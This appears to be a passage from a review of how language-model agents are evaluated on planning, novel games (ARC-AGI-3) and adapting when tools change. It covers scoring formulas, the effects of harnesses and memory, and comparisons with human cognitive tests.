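The policies that models wrote from meaningless names solved all 90 problems in each of three domains, so these models often did not need the meaning of the words to find a general method. Chen and colleagues could not explain why value functions sometimes improved when that meaning was removed. Chance is a plausible explanation, because they tested one selected program per condition, and a lucky program affects all 90 results in its domain.

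Like Corrêa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1. The model lost 41 per cent of its successes when it had to write out every action itself, so the disguise may interfere more with carrying out a method than with devising one. However, Chen and colleagues also used shorter labels and chose among programs from several models, so the difference could have other causes. The search program also helped by looking ahead, which means a value function only needs to be a rough guide.

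### Shortest plans

In Blocksworld, a model can find a valid plan without looking ahead. It can put every block on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, two to put it on the table and two to put it in place. Gemini 3.1 Pro often used this method in Corrêa and colleagues' tests, which accepted any valid plan. A model that has learned the method only needs to recognise where it applies.

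A shortest plan is harder to produce by following a routine. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could find one, both in ordinary Blocksworld and in a version that didn't mention blocks. In the second version, the puzzle is a graph, a set of points with links between them. The table becomes a root, the blocks become nodes that hang from it in chains, and the hand becomes a "transfer node" that can hold one node at a time. Unstacking a block becomes detaching a node from its parent. The prompt states all the rules and the goal, and includes a solved example.

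In most of the problems, each tower contains at most one block that the goal mentions, and the lowest block of the goal tower is already on the table. The shortest plan then has a simple formula:

length = 2 × (number of blocks on top of the target blocks) + 2 × (number of target blocks − 1)

The easiest problem in one series has two target blocks, one under seven others and one under three. Removing the ten blocks on top of them takes 20 actions and putting one target on the other takes two, so the shortest plan has 22 actions.

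| | Shortest plans found in Blocksworld | Shortest plans found in the graph version |
|---|---|---|
| One target block, increasingly high towers (48 problems) | 13 | 14 |
| More and higher towers, more target blocks (33 problems) | 16 | 14 |

In both series, every valid plan was as short as possible. The longest had 1,284 actions and came from the graph version. In a third series, with a target block in every tower, most of the valid plans in the graph version were longer than necessary, usually by only two actions.

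The totals for the two versions are similar, but the model did not solve the same problems in each. For instance, it solved the 22-action problem with blocks but not as a graph, and it solved several of the largest problems only as graphs. Because the model gave only one plan per problem, it is hard to know how much of this difference is luck.

The results only partly support Bohnet and colleagues' conclusion that the model can reason about the structure of a problem without help from the words. "Root", "leaf", "attach" and "detach" are ordinary terms in computer science, and they describe what the actions do about as well as "stack" and "table" did. The graph version therefore replaced the hints from blocks with hints from another familiar subject. It is better evidence that the model can recognise a structure in a new setting than that it can solve the problem without meaningful words.

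The shortest plans are also weaker evidence of looking ahead than their length suggests. Because the target blocks are in separate towers, the model can deal with each tower in turn without affecting the others. Bohnet and colleagues tested a harder arrangement, with ordinary names and two target blocks in each tower, in which the towers could interfere with one another. The shortest plan for these problems places the upper target directly on the goal tower at the right moment, instead of leaving it on the table for later. Gemini 3 Pro produced valid plans for 18 of the 50 problems, but only 5 were as short as possible.

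### What obfuscation leaves in place

Obfuscation removes the hints that meaningful words give, but it leaves nearly every other cue. Corrêa and colleagues' prompt addresses the model as "a highly-skilled professor in AI planning" and tells it to find a plan. The files state every rule, every starting fact and the exact goal. The model does not have to notice that the situation calls for a plan, find out by experiment what an action does, or decide whether it has finished. Many of the frontal patients had trouble with demands like these.

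In most of these tests, the model also writes its whole plan in one reply, without seeing the results of its early moves. An agent that tried an illegal move would normally see an error message and could try something else, so the scores may underestimate what the same model could do in a harness. The tests also don't measure whether the model would change its plan after an unexpected result.

The structure of the problem also remains, so a tester who wants an unfamiliar structure has to invent a new domain. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) adds two new domains to three standard ones. In one, the planner assigns internet traffic to servers with limited capacity, and the other is set in a hospital. The researchers attach random characters to object names but keep action names meaningful, because they think obscuring the actions would test symbol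 manipulation instead of planning in natural language.

Using meaningful names in a new domain is sensible for testing agents that will work in offices and hospitals, where words have their usual meanings. But a model may then do well because it knows how hospitals work. Renaming the parts of an old domain removes the familiar words but keeps the familiar structure. A tester could combine the two methods by giving a model the same new domain twice, once with meaningful names and once with single letters. If the model succeeded both times, it would be hard to attribute its success to the words or to recognizing the domain.

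Such a test would also help settle how much of Kambhampati's argument still holds. GPT-4's scores collapsed on renamed puzzles, which fits the view that language models retrieve plans instead of working them out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores fell only slightly, which is strong evidence against any version of that view in which success depends on familiar words. The model could still be retrieving general methods for familiar structures, and testing it in new domains is the way to find out. Even in a new domain, it would have read the rules and the goal before choosing its first action.

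## Games with no instructions and no stated goal

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small video games, on 25 March 2026. Players have to discover the rules and the goal of each game, whereas a renamed Blocksworld puzzle still states both. The best AI model scored less than 1 per cent at launch, and by December a newer one had scored 100 per cent. Much of the rise came from better models, but part of it came from changes to the harness, and OpenAI and the foundation disagreed about which harness measures a model correctly.

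### What a player sees and does

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. A language model gets the grid as text. The player takes an action, sees the new grid and acts again. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The ARC Prize Foundation's games use at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. The player knows which actions a game accepts but not what they do. In a game with clicking, the first click has 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible targets.

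A model's prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and then explains how to reply. It doesn't define winning, and the model finds out what counts as winning only when a level ends and the next one starts. The games therefore still give the model some cues. It knows from the prompt that there is a goal to find, and it can tell from each new level that it has just done something right. An agent doing office work might have neither cue.

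Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic way of playing, and later levels add rules and combine them with earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the game tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols. A player who gets through the first maze by luck will be badly prepared for the guards. When GPT-6 Astra played tu93 in a harness that let it write code, it first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for predicting the patrols.

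The designers tried to stop anyone from winning by recalling another game. They relied on very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They published only a four-character code for each game, because a descriptive name could reveal the goal. To check that two games were different enough, they compared programs that solved them. If one program could solve both games and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

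Random search had beaten some of the preview games, so the designers also guarded against wins by luck. They ran automated players for up to a million random actions and required that these players never beat a level after the first. First levels could be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of a game called ls20 once in 355 tries.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. The foundation keeps 55 hidden games for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The public games are easier, and their rules overlap little with those of the hidden games. Scores on the public games never appear on the official leaderboard. To show that a high score on them can mean little, the foundation released a program that scores 100 per cent by replaying people's moves.

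### Counting actions

The score depends on action efficiency, meaning how few actions an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. For each level, the technical report compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = min(1, h ÷ a)²

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that finishes in 25 scores (20 ÷ 25)² = 64 per cent, and one that takes 40 scores 25 per cent. An agent that needs 20 or fewer scores 100 per cent. Official tests stop an agent at five times the human baseline, here 100 actions, so finishing a level scores at least (1 ÷ 5)² = 4 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before a move without lowering its score. This gives an advantage to agents that work things out by reasoning rather than by trial and error.

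Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so an agent that plays the first level perfectly and then gets stuck scores 1 ÷ 21, or about 5 per cent, for that game. The overall score is the average across all games.

Very different performances can produce similar scores. An agent that finishes every level with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25 per cent. An agent that plays the first three of six levels perfectly and never finishes the fourth scores 6 ÷ 21, or about 29 per cent. The first agent worked out the whole game, while the second may have missed a rule.

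ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains two changes made to the scoring in April 2026. The baseline changed from the second-lowest number of actions by any tester to the median. One reason was that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest number of actions impossible to achieve. The maximum score for a level also rose from 100 to 115 per cent, so that one weak level would lower a strong player's total by less. ARC Prize estimated that the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

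### How people did

ARC Prize tested members of the public in San Francisco. It did not select them for their skill at puzzles, did not mention AI to them, and gave them the same information it gave the models. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and participants received $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game, and the median attempt took 7.4 minutes. According to the technical report, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. The April study reports 458 participants, perhaps because ARC Prize excluded people who had rushed through the games looking for easy ones.

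ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100 per cent, which means that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each game. Individuals did much worse, finishing 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) on the 25 public games. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

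The baseline is more demanding than it sounds because it is the median among people who completed the level, which excludes those who got stuck. On the last level of bp35, it depends on two people. In another respect, the comparison favours machines, because people earned a bonus for finishing games, not for saving moves, and may find it quicker to press a key and see what happens than to think first.

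### From under 1 per cent to 100 per cent

The scores in this table come from ARC Prize's official testing, which uses hidden games. The standard harness carries forward only what a model writes in its visible replies. The provider harness uses the memory features that the model's developer built for it.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | – |
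| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The March announcement gave frontier AI's score as 0.26 per cent, which matches GPT-5.4's result in the technical report. The highest score at launch was Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.37 per cent. If all 55 games had six levels, an agent could score 0.37 per cent by playing the first level perfectly in about four of them and failing every other level.

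In July, the technology site The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2 per cent, four times the previous record, and that GPT-5.6 Sol had since beaten this with 38.3 per cent in a harness built by OpenAI. The two scores are not comparable because OpenAI used the public games. Even in the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on those games, compared with 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones.

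The turning point came in September, when GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum reasoning effort, scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the provider harness. The 99.9 per cent score came from a run at a lower setting. In the 98.6 per cent run, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games. Instead, leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to play it about as efficiently as people.

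People showed a similar pattern in at least one game. In cd82, 2 of 11 players never got past the second level, but most of the others finished the game.

ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. Entries had to be open source and run without internet access, which excluded commercial models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, outside the competition, GPT-6.2 Astra had already become the first model to reach 100 per cent, in the provider harness, while Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard one. These scores are not directly comparable with Tufa Labs' score, because the competition had its own hidden games and strict limits on computing power.

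### Solving a level without learning the game

Agents first made progress on these games by exploring, which did not require them to work out the goal. StochasticGoose, a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, won a preview competition in the summer of 2025. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games. The runner-up built a map of the positions it had seen. Both tried as many actions as they could to reach a winning position.

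Language models could also solve a level without learning the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* followed the moves and reasoning of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 through 160 replays and found this to be one of their typical failures. Suppose a level ends when a block slides into a matching gap. A player who knocks the block in by accident on the way to a door may conclude that the door was the goal. The player will then head for another door in the next level, but reaching it won't end the level.

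The accident would earn the player at most about 5 per cent of that game's score, and the false rule could keep the player from earning the rest. This is a good reason to give later levels more weight. It also means a very low score could come from a model that learned nothing or from one that learned a wrong rule early and kept it.

OpenAI looked at GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts in July and found that the model thought for a long time about each action but made almost no progress. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels after OpenAI changed the harness.

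### What the harness threw away

Models such as GPT-5.6 Sol generate private reasoning before they reply, and the official harness discarded this reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and the short notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also limited the history to 175,000 characters and dropped the oldest messages first. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history can hold only about 42 grids. People take around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, so a model playing it could lose the record of how the level began before reaching the end.

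OpenAI began keeping the private reasoning from one turn to the next and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The public games are a poor guide to how a model would do on hidden ones, but they are adequate for this comparison because the model and the games stayed the same.

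Neither change gives the model a hint, because both only return what it has already seen or worked out. The official harness had therefore removed memory as well as instructions, and a low score could not show which loss was responsible. The people in the study kept their memories, and they would probably have done badly too if they had forgotten every thought after each key press, however good they were at planning.

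Missing memory was not GPT-5.6 Sol's only problem, since even with both changes it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. But ARC Prize later made the same comparison with GPT-6 Astra on hidden games, and the newer model's difficulties almost disappeared:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
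| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The same model did far better once the testers removed an obstacle without adding a cue, as Firestone's argument about unfair formats predicts.

In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little, possibly because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. The results with reasoning set to "none" also complicate OpenAI's account. Astra should have had little private reasoning to preserve at that setting, yet the provider harness still raised its score by more than 60 points. Either compaction matters a great deal, or the setting does not switch off everything the model carries from turn to turn.

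ARC Prize has a reasonable defence of the standard harness. A model sees everything it needs to solve the game, and whatever it writes in its reply is available on the next turn, so it can keep its plans by writing them down. The foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage this without special software, and a single simple harness lets it compare models from different companies. Astra took useful notes, inventing a compact shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and which steps of a plan remained.

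On this view, deciding what to write down is part of the task. This skill is important for agents, but it is different from planning. It resembles what the patients in the Six Elements Test struggled to do, which was to keep track of their own activity without help. GPT-6.2 Astra led Gemini 4 Argon by 20.5 points in the standard harness but by only 2.5 points in the provider harness, so most of the gap in the standard harness may have come from how well the two models coped without their usual memory. It is hard to be sure, because both scores in the provider harness are so close to the maximum that a real difference in ability might not show.

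ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score and labels the conditions. The provider harness is the better test of whether a model can work out a new game, because it removes the instructions without removing memory.

### A harness that prescribes a method

Schema, another harness, preserves memory and also has the AI build a model of the game's rules, test it against what happens, and use it to plan. Schema's developers, as quoted by the forum user westurner, reported 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3 per cent on the same games in OpenAI's harness.

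This procedure is a cue because it points to what to do, even though it reveals nothing about any particular game. Similarly, the reminders that helped the patient LG find his way to work didn't include the route. The Schema result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol could model a new game and plan in it when prompted, but much weaker evidence that it would have done so unprompted.

The procedure may not explain all of the improvement, because Schema also changes what the model can store and look up. A harness called PRO-LONG, which keeps the history in an external log from which the model retrieves what it needs, helps separate the two effects. PRO-LONG scored about as well as Schema with roughly a fifth of the tokens in research cited by Strands Agents, a toolkit whose ARC-AGI-3 agent builds on PRO-LONG. If a searchable record works nearly as well as a prescribed procedure, most of Schema's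 benefit probably came from memory. But PRO-LONG also lets the model write and run code, so it does not test memory alone.

When Astra played in PRO-LONG, it built its own tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search through possible moves and check predictions against what happened. This is close to the method Schema prescribes. Astra also scored at least 96.7 per cent on hidden games at every reasoning setting in the provider harness, which prescribes no method. Astra, released soon after the summer, could therefore do without whatever help GPT-5.6 Sol had needed then.

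The ARC Prize Foundation's main objection to specialised harnesses is that their designers may be supplying the intelligence. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0 on bp35. The foundation took this as clear evidence that such gains do not carry over to unseen games.

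Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three games the researchers had targeted, so the harness seems to have worked on one new game but not the other. People also found bp35 much harder, and 2 of 14 finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87. The harness may have failed on bp35 because the game was hard rather than because it was new.

By December there was stronger evidence that specialised systems can cope with games their designers have not seen. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56 per cent on the provisional leaderboard with an open-source model, one graphics processor and nine hours of computing. The agent tests its ideas about the rules by trying short series of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Nobody trained the model on the test games. This general method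 for learning games worked on new ones, but people designed it for the benchmark, so the result is not evidence that the underlying model would have come up with the method alone.

### Exploring first and taking the test later

ARC-AGI-3 counts every action from the first, so its score combines the actions an agent uses to learn how a game works with those it uses to play it. An agent that experiments for a long time and then plays perfectly can get the same score as one that understands the rules immediately but plans badly.

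*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier et al., 2025) introduces WorldTest, a procedure that separates exploration from testing. The agent first explores an environment with no goal and no score, then takes a test in a related but altered environment. AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds with 129 tests of three kinds. Depending on the test, the agent must fill in hidden parts of a sequence, plan a way to reach a given state, or notice that one of the rules has changed.

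The two benchmarks remove different cues. During the first phase of WorldTest, the agent doesn't know what the test will be, so it has to decide what is worth finding out. It is told the goal before it has to plan. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent is never told the goal and has to work it out while its moves are being counted. If an agent did well on AutumnBench's planning tests and badly on ARC-AGI-3, the most likely causes would be difficulty working out goals or wasteful exploration, not an inability to plan.

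Asking an agent to predict what will happen, or to notice a change, can also reveal that it solved a level without learning the game. The player who thinks that doors end levels would predict the wrong outcome if asked what happens when the block reaches the gap.

Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three leading models from 2025, and the people did better. Those models are more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result does not show what current agents can do.

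### Fixed rules and definite endings

ARC Prize does not treat Astra's score as proof of general intelligence, and the limitations it cites come mostly from the design of the games. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who sees a key open a gate once can rely on it from then on. An agent in an office has less certainty, because a request that failed in the morning may succeed in the afternoon for reasons the agent can't see.

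The games are also closed. Each has fixed rules and a definite goal, though the player has to find the goal, and the game shows when a level is over. PF, the architect who tried to redesign a laboratory, had to judge for himself when his design was complete. An agent can finish all 135 games without ever having to make such a judgment. Faisal reports that the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require players to come up with new ideas.

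## Routines that outlast a change in the task

The services an office agent relies on can change, unlike the rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game. If one stops working, the agent has to drop a routine that was right the day before. Psychologists have tested people's ability to do this since the 1940s, and one of their tests now has a version for agents.

### Water jars and sorted cards

In 1942 Abraham Luchins published an experiment in which people used three jars to measure out an amount of water. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice:

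127 − 21 − (2 × 3) = 100

Some people practised on a series of jar problems that could all be solved with the formula B − A − 2C. Later problems also had a shortcut. For example, with jars of 15 (A), 39 (B) and 3 (C) units and a target of 18, the formula still works, but adding 15 and 3 is easier. Most people who had practised the formula kept using it, while nearly everyone who hadn't practised took the shortcut. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a setting or an attitude.

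Missing a shortcut only wastes a little time. A routine does more harm when it no longer works. *Mind the Trap* includes a problem with jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6. The formula gives 39 − 14 − (2 × 8) = 9, but the right answer is 14 − 8. According to *Using position rather than color at the traffic light*, people who have practiced the formula take longer to solve such problems or never solve them, and some keep starting with the wrong jar even while they look for another method.

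People who have practised one method may be able to see an alternative but not look for it. For a different puzzle from Luchins's, *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy* attributes the effect to people's understanding of the problem and their unwillingness to explore. Luchins's results fit this explanation. After the warning "Don't be blind", which gave no hint about the answer, over half of the practised group used the simplest solution.

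In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards showing shapes that vary in kind, colour and number. They have to work out which of these to sort by, and the tester says only "right" or "wrong". After a run of cards, the rule changes without warning. A person who still sorts by the old rule, as some patients with frontal lobe damage do, makes a perseverative error. Healthy adults need about two cards to find the new rule, according to *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025).

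De Langis and colleagues also gave a written version of the card-sorting task to six language models from 2024. The models sorted only 27 to 44 per cent of the cards correctly, although the instructions warned them that the rule would change. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

### Tools that stop working without notice

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts the card test to office work. In the main version, an agent handles up to 90 requests in one session, each to find a meeting time and draft an email proposing it. The agent can look for a time with any of 15 tools, divided into three groups of five. All 15 take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at any moment. The others return only a failure message.

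The tools' names and descriptions contain no hint about which group works. Ye ran an automated check for such hints and varied the order of the tools between runs.

Call the groups A, B and C. Group A works for the first 15 requests and B for the next 25. After request 40, Ye saved the session and continued it in three ways:

- A starts working again.
- C works for the first time.
- B carries on working, as a control.

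Where A or C took over, Ye split the session in three again after request 65. This produced six longer schedules, which make nine with the three that end at request 65. The three continuations share the same history, so any difference between them comes from the change or from chance. The agent keeps its full history throughout, and the only sign of a change is that its calls begin to fail.

Ye's main measure is set-shifting accuracy. For each stretch that follows a change, or the control's lack of one, it takes the share of the agent's searches that used the working group. It then multiplies the shares:

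set-shifting accuracy = share in stretch 1 × share in stretch 2 × …

Suppose the working group changes from A to B and then back to A. In each of the two stretches the agent makes 50 searches, 26 of them with the working group. Both shares are 26 ÷ 50 = 0.52, so its accuracy is

0.52 × 0.52 ≈ 0.27

The counts are invented, but GPT-5.5's average accuracy on this schedule really was 0.27, with a share of 0.52 after the second change. It also completed nearly every task after that change. A task counts as complete if the agent calls at least one working tool, uses the supporting tools it needs and does nothing forbidden, such as sending the email. Extra calls to broken tools lower accuracy but don't stop a task from counting as complete.

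### Locking on and hedging

Ye ran each schedule 16 times with each of four models. The hardest change was from B to C, a group that had never worked before:

| | Set-shifting accuracy | Requests with no call to the working group | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.06 | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.15 | 57% | 39% |

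DeepSeek's accuracy was more than twice GPT-5.5's, but it completed far fewer tasks.

DeepSeek tended to stick to a single group, so in many runs its share was close to 1 or 0. In one run it chose A at the start and stayed with it through the changes to B and C. At request 41, the user wanted a meeting on Tuesday morning, and both of the agent's searches failed. It noted "All failed", took an afternoon time from a tool for comparing time zones, and drafted the email. It handled the next 24 requests the same way.

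An agent can only persist with a routine it has adopted. Ye therefore checked which runs had settled on B before B stopped working. DeepSeek had done so in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these runs missed the working group after the change to C, they nearly always went back to B, the same mistake as a perseverative error in card sorting. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs. It mostly failed to form a routine around the working group, so its low score is weak evidence about whether it could abandon one.

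GPT-5.5's accuracy was low because it made extra calls whether or not anything had just changed. After the change to C, it called all three groups on about half of the requests. If it had simply been stuck on B, its accuracy in the control would have been much higher when B kept working than when A replaced it, as DeepSeek's was (0.82 and 0.41). GPT-5.5's accuracy was almost the same in both cases (0.28 and 0.27).

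Ye's agents could hedge by calling several groups, so they could complete the task without deciding which group worked. The card test doesn't allow this, because each card can go on only one pile. Even with hedging, GPT-5.5 completed only 69 per cent of tasks after the last change on the schedule A, B, A, C. It also kept calling groups that had been failing for dozens of requests, which may be sensible if each call costs little.

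GPT-5.5 could stop calling several groups of tools when the descriptions gave it a reason to. In a separate experiment with five groups of cloud-storage tools, it called all five on every request when Ye described them as parts of one service, but only about one when Ye described them as rival providers. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in only six runs, also called several groups after the change to C, but it made 97 per cent of its searches with A when A returned.

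### An instruction to switch

Ye then added a short instruction to the agents' prompt. It told them to reuse whichever tool had succeeded most recently, to change groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups on the same request. This table gives the average accuracy over the schedules, and how often the agents missed the working group when it was C:

| | Accuracy without the instruction | Accuracy with it | Missed C without it | Missed C with it |
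|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 | 36% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 34% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 | 61% | 52% |

Part of GPT-5.5's improvement probably comes from the ban on mixing groups. An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool on every request has an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after two changes. If it drops the broken tool, its accuracy rises to 1, although it completes no more tasks than before. Ye gives no completion rates for the agents with the instruction, but GPT-5.5 also stopped missing C. Since it cannot complete a task without the working group, at least some of the improvement is real.

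DeepSeek's change was easier to see. In one run with the instruction, it tried B at request 41, then A, then C. C worked, and DeepSeek used only C from then on.

When a cue restores performance, the earlier failure was not simply a lack of ability. DeepSeek could switch groups but often didn't unless prompted. What else the result shows depends on how much the cue revealed. The patient LG's reminders left the route to him, whereas Ye's instruction supplied the method. The result therefore shows that the two stronger models could follow a rule for switching, but not that they would have thought of one.

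A weaker cue did not help. Ye reworded the failure message to say that the tool was temporarily unavailable, which made the change easier to notice. On a schedule with three changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 0.06 to 0.05 and DeepSeek's from 0.36 to 0.34. These results come from only five and four runs, but they suggest that the agents knew enough about the failure and lacked a policy for dealing with it. Nobody has tried the equivalent of "Don't be blind" in this test, which would warn the agents that old habits may fail without telling them what to do instead.

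The condition without the instruction also contained cues. The harness's standard prompt called for "targeted and efficient" exploration from every agent, which may have discouraged some from trying unfamiliar tools.

Giving MiMo and Gemini the instruction did not show why they had trouble. They may have been unable to follow it over a long session, or there may have been another cause.

A company could give its agents this instruction in advance, because it doesn't mention a particular tool or date. But the instruction suits Ye's test unusually well, because a tool there either always works or always fails until the next change. Real services also have brief faults, so an agent that abandoned a good tool after one error would sometimes be worse off.

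### Leaving a route that works

Agents can also fail by straying from a method that would have worked. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for this in records from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 software and office tasks three times. In 515 cases, the same model succeeded at a task on some attempts and failed on others, so comparing those attempts holds the model and the task constant.

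For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. The next step was to measure how closely each run matched the list:

overlap = tools in both the run and the list ÷ tools in either

If the list has four tools and a run uses three of them plus one other, the overlap is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. In the 488 cases with enough data, the overlap was on average 0.06 higher for a model's successful runs than for its failed runs at the same task. The difference is small, and in about 40 per cent of cases the successful runs were no closer to the list than the failed ones.

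Successful and failed runs looked much alike for the first half of the task and differed more towards the end. After a call to a tool outside the list, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too.

Lee concludes that random drift away from the usual path causes many of these failures. The data fit another explanation nearly as well. An agent may try unusual tools because it is already failing for some other reason, such as a misread file, and that would also produce a gap that appears late. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved factor could be responsible, and proposes an experiment that pushes some runs back towards the usual tools three-quarters of the way through.

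Lee also estimates from existing records that restarting the third of runs with the lowest overlap at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent, but nobody has tried it. Such a monitor could do harm in Ye's test, where it would restart an agent for abandoning a tool that had just broken. Agents sometimes need to leave the usual path, so they need some way to tell whether it still works. Many seem to be poor at this. In Lee's data, agents retried the tool that had just failed after about 47 per cent of errors, in both successful and failed runs.

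### Acting later without a reminder

Ye's agents saw their calls fail, but an agent that has promised to do something later may get no signal when the time comes. The best test of this for agents is PM-Bench, Liu and Gabriel's simulated week. It has 80 steps, each with a short scene to read, and 81 scored tasks.

Many tasks become due when something happens in the scene. Others depend on the time, which the agent learns only by checking a clock. The hardest depend on ten other channels, such as email or a library's notices, which the agent also has to check without being prompted.

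The score penalises both forgetting a task and doing one at the wrong moment:

score = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

An agent that does six of eight tasks on time and adds two that are not due scores 12 ÷ (12 + 2 + 2) = 75 per cent.

GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 79.1 per cent, in a setup that let it switch on regular nudges to check the channels. The paper's abstract gives its score as 65.1 per cent, but that is the average of all eight models in this setup. When a task depended on a channel other than the clock, the models did it on time in at most 16.7 per cent of cases on average, whichever setup they used. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed a task because it never looked at the library's notices. Some of the eight models were small, and all are older than the current leading models.

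More reminders did not reliably help. Automatic reminders every 30 minutes raised the models' success at clock tasks from 46 to 60 per cent, but they also raised the number of wrong actions from 199 to 489, and the average score fell slightly.

PM-Bench leaves some reminders in place. At each step, the agent sees an action menu that mixes real tasks, such as "Take antibiotic at breakfast", with decoys. As in the Six Elements Test, the main difficulty is deciding when to act.

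*TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from action more cleanly, although it tested chat models, not agents. In one conversation, a user mentions putting a cello in the boot of a taxi. Much later the user writes that they have arrived, and a helpful model would mention the cello. In a second version, the user asks where the cello is. GPT-4o answered at least 98 per cent of such questions correctly, even in conversations of 100,000 tokens. But it spoke up unasked over 90 per cent of the time in the shortest conversations and under 40 per cent of the time in the longest. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) reports a similar gap between having information and using it in tool-using agents, which failed to act on a correct fact available to them about half the time.

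A high rate of reminders can also be misleading. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave the needed reminder in 98 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' standard conversations, but when the user had already dealt with the problem, it stayed silent only 44 per cent of the time. Much of its success may have come from a habit of reminding users regardless of need, a form of hedging like GPT-5.5's extra calls.

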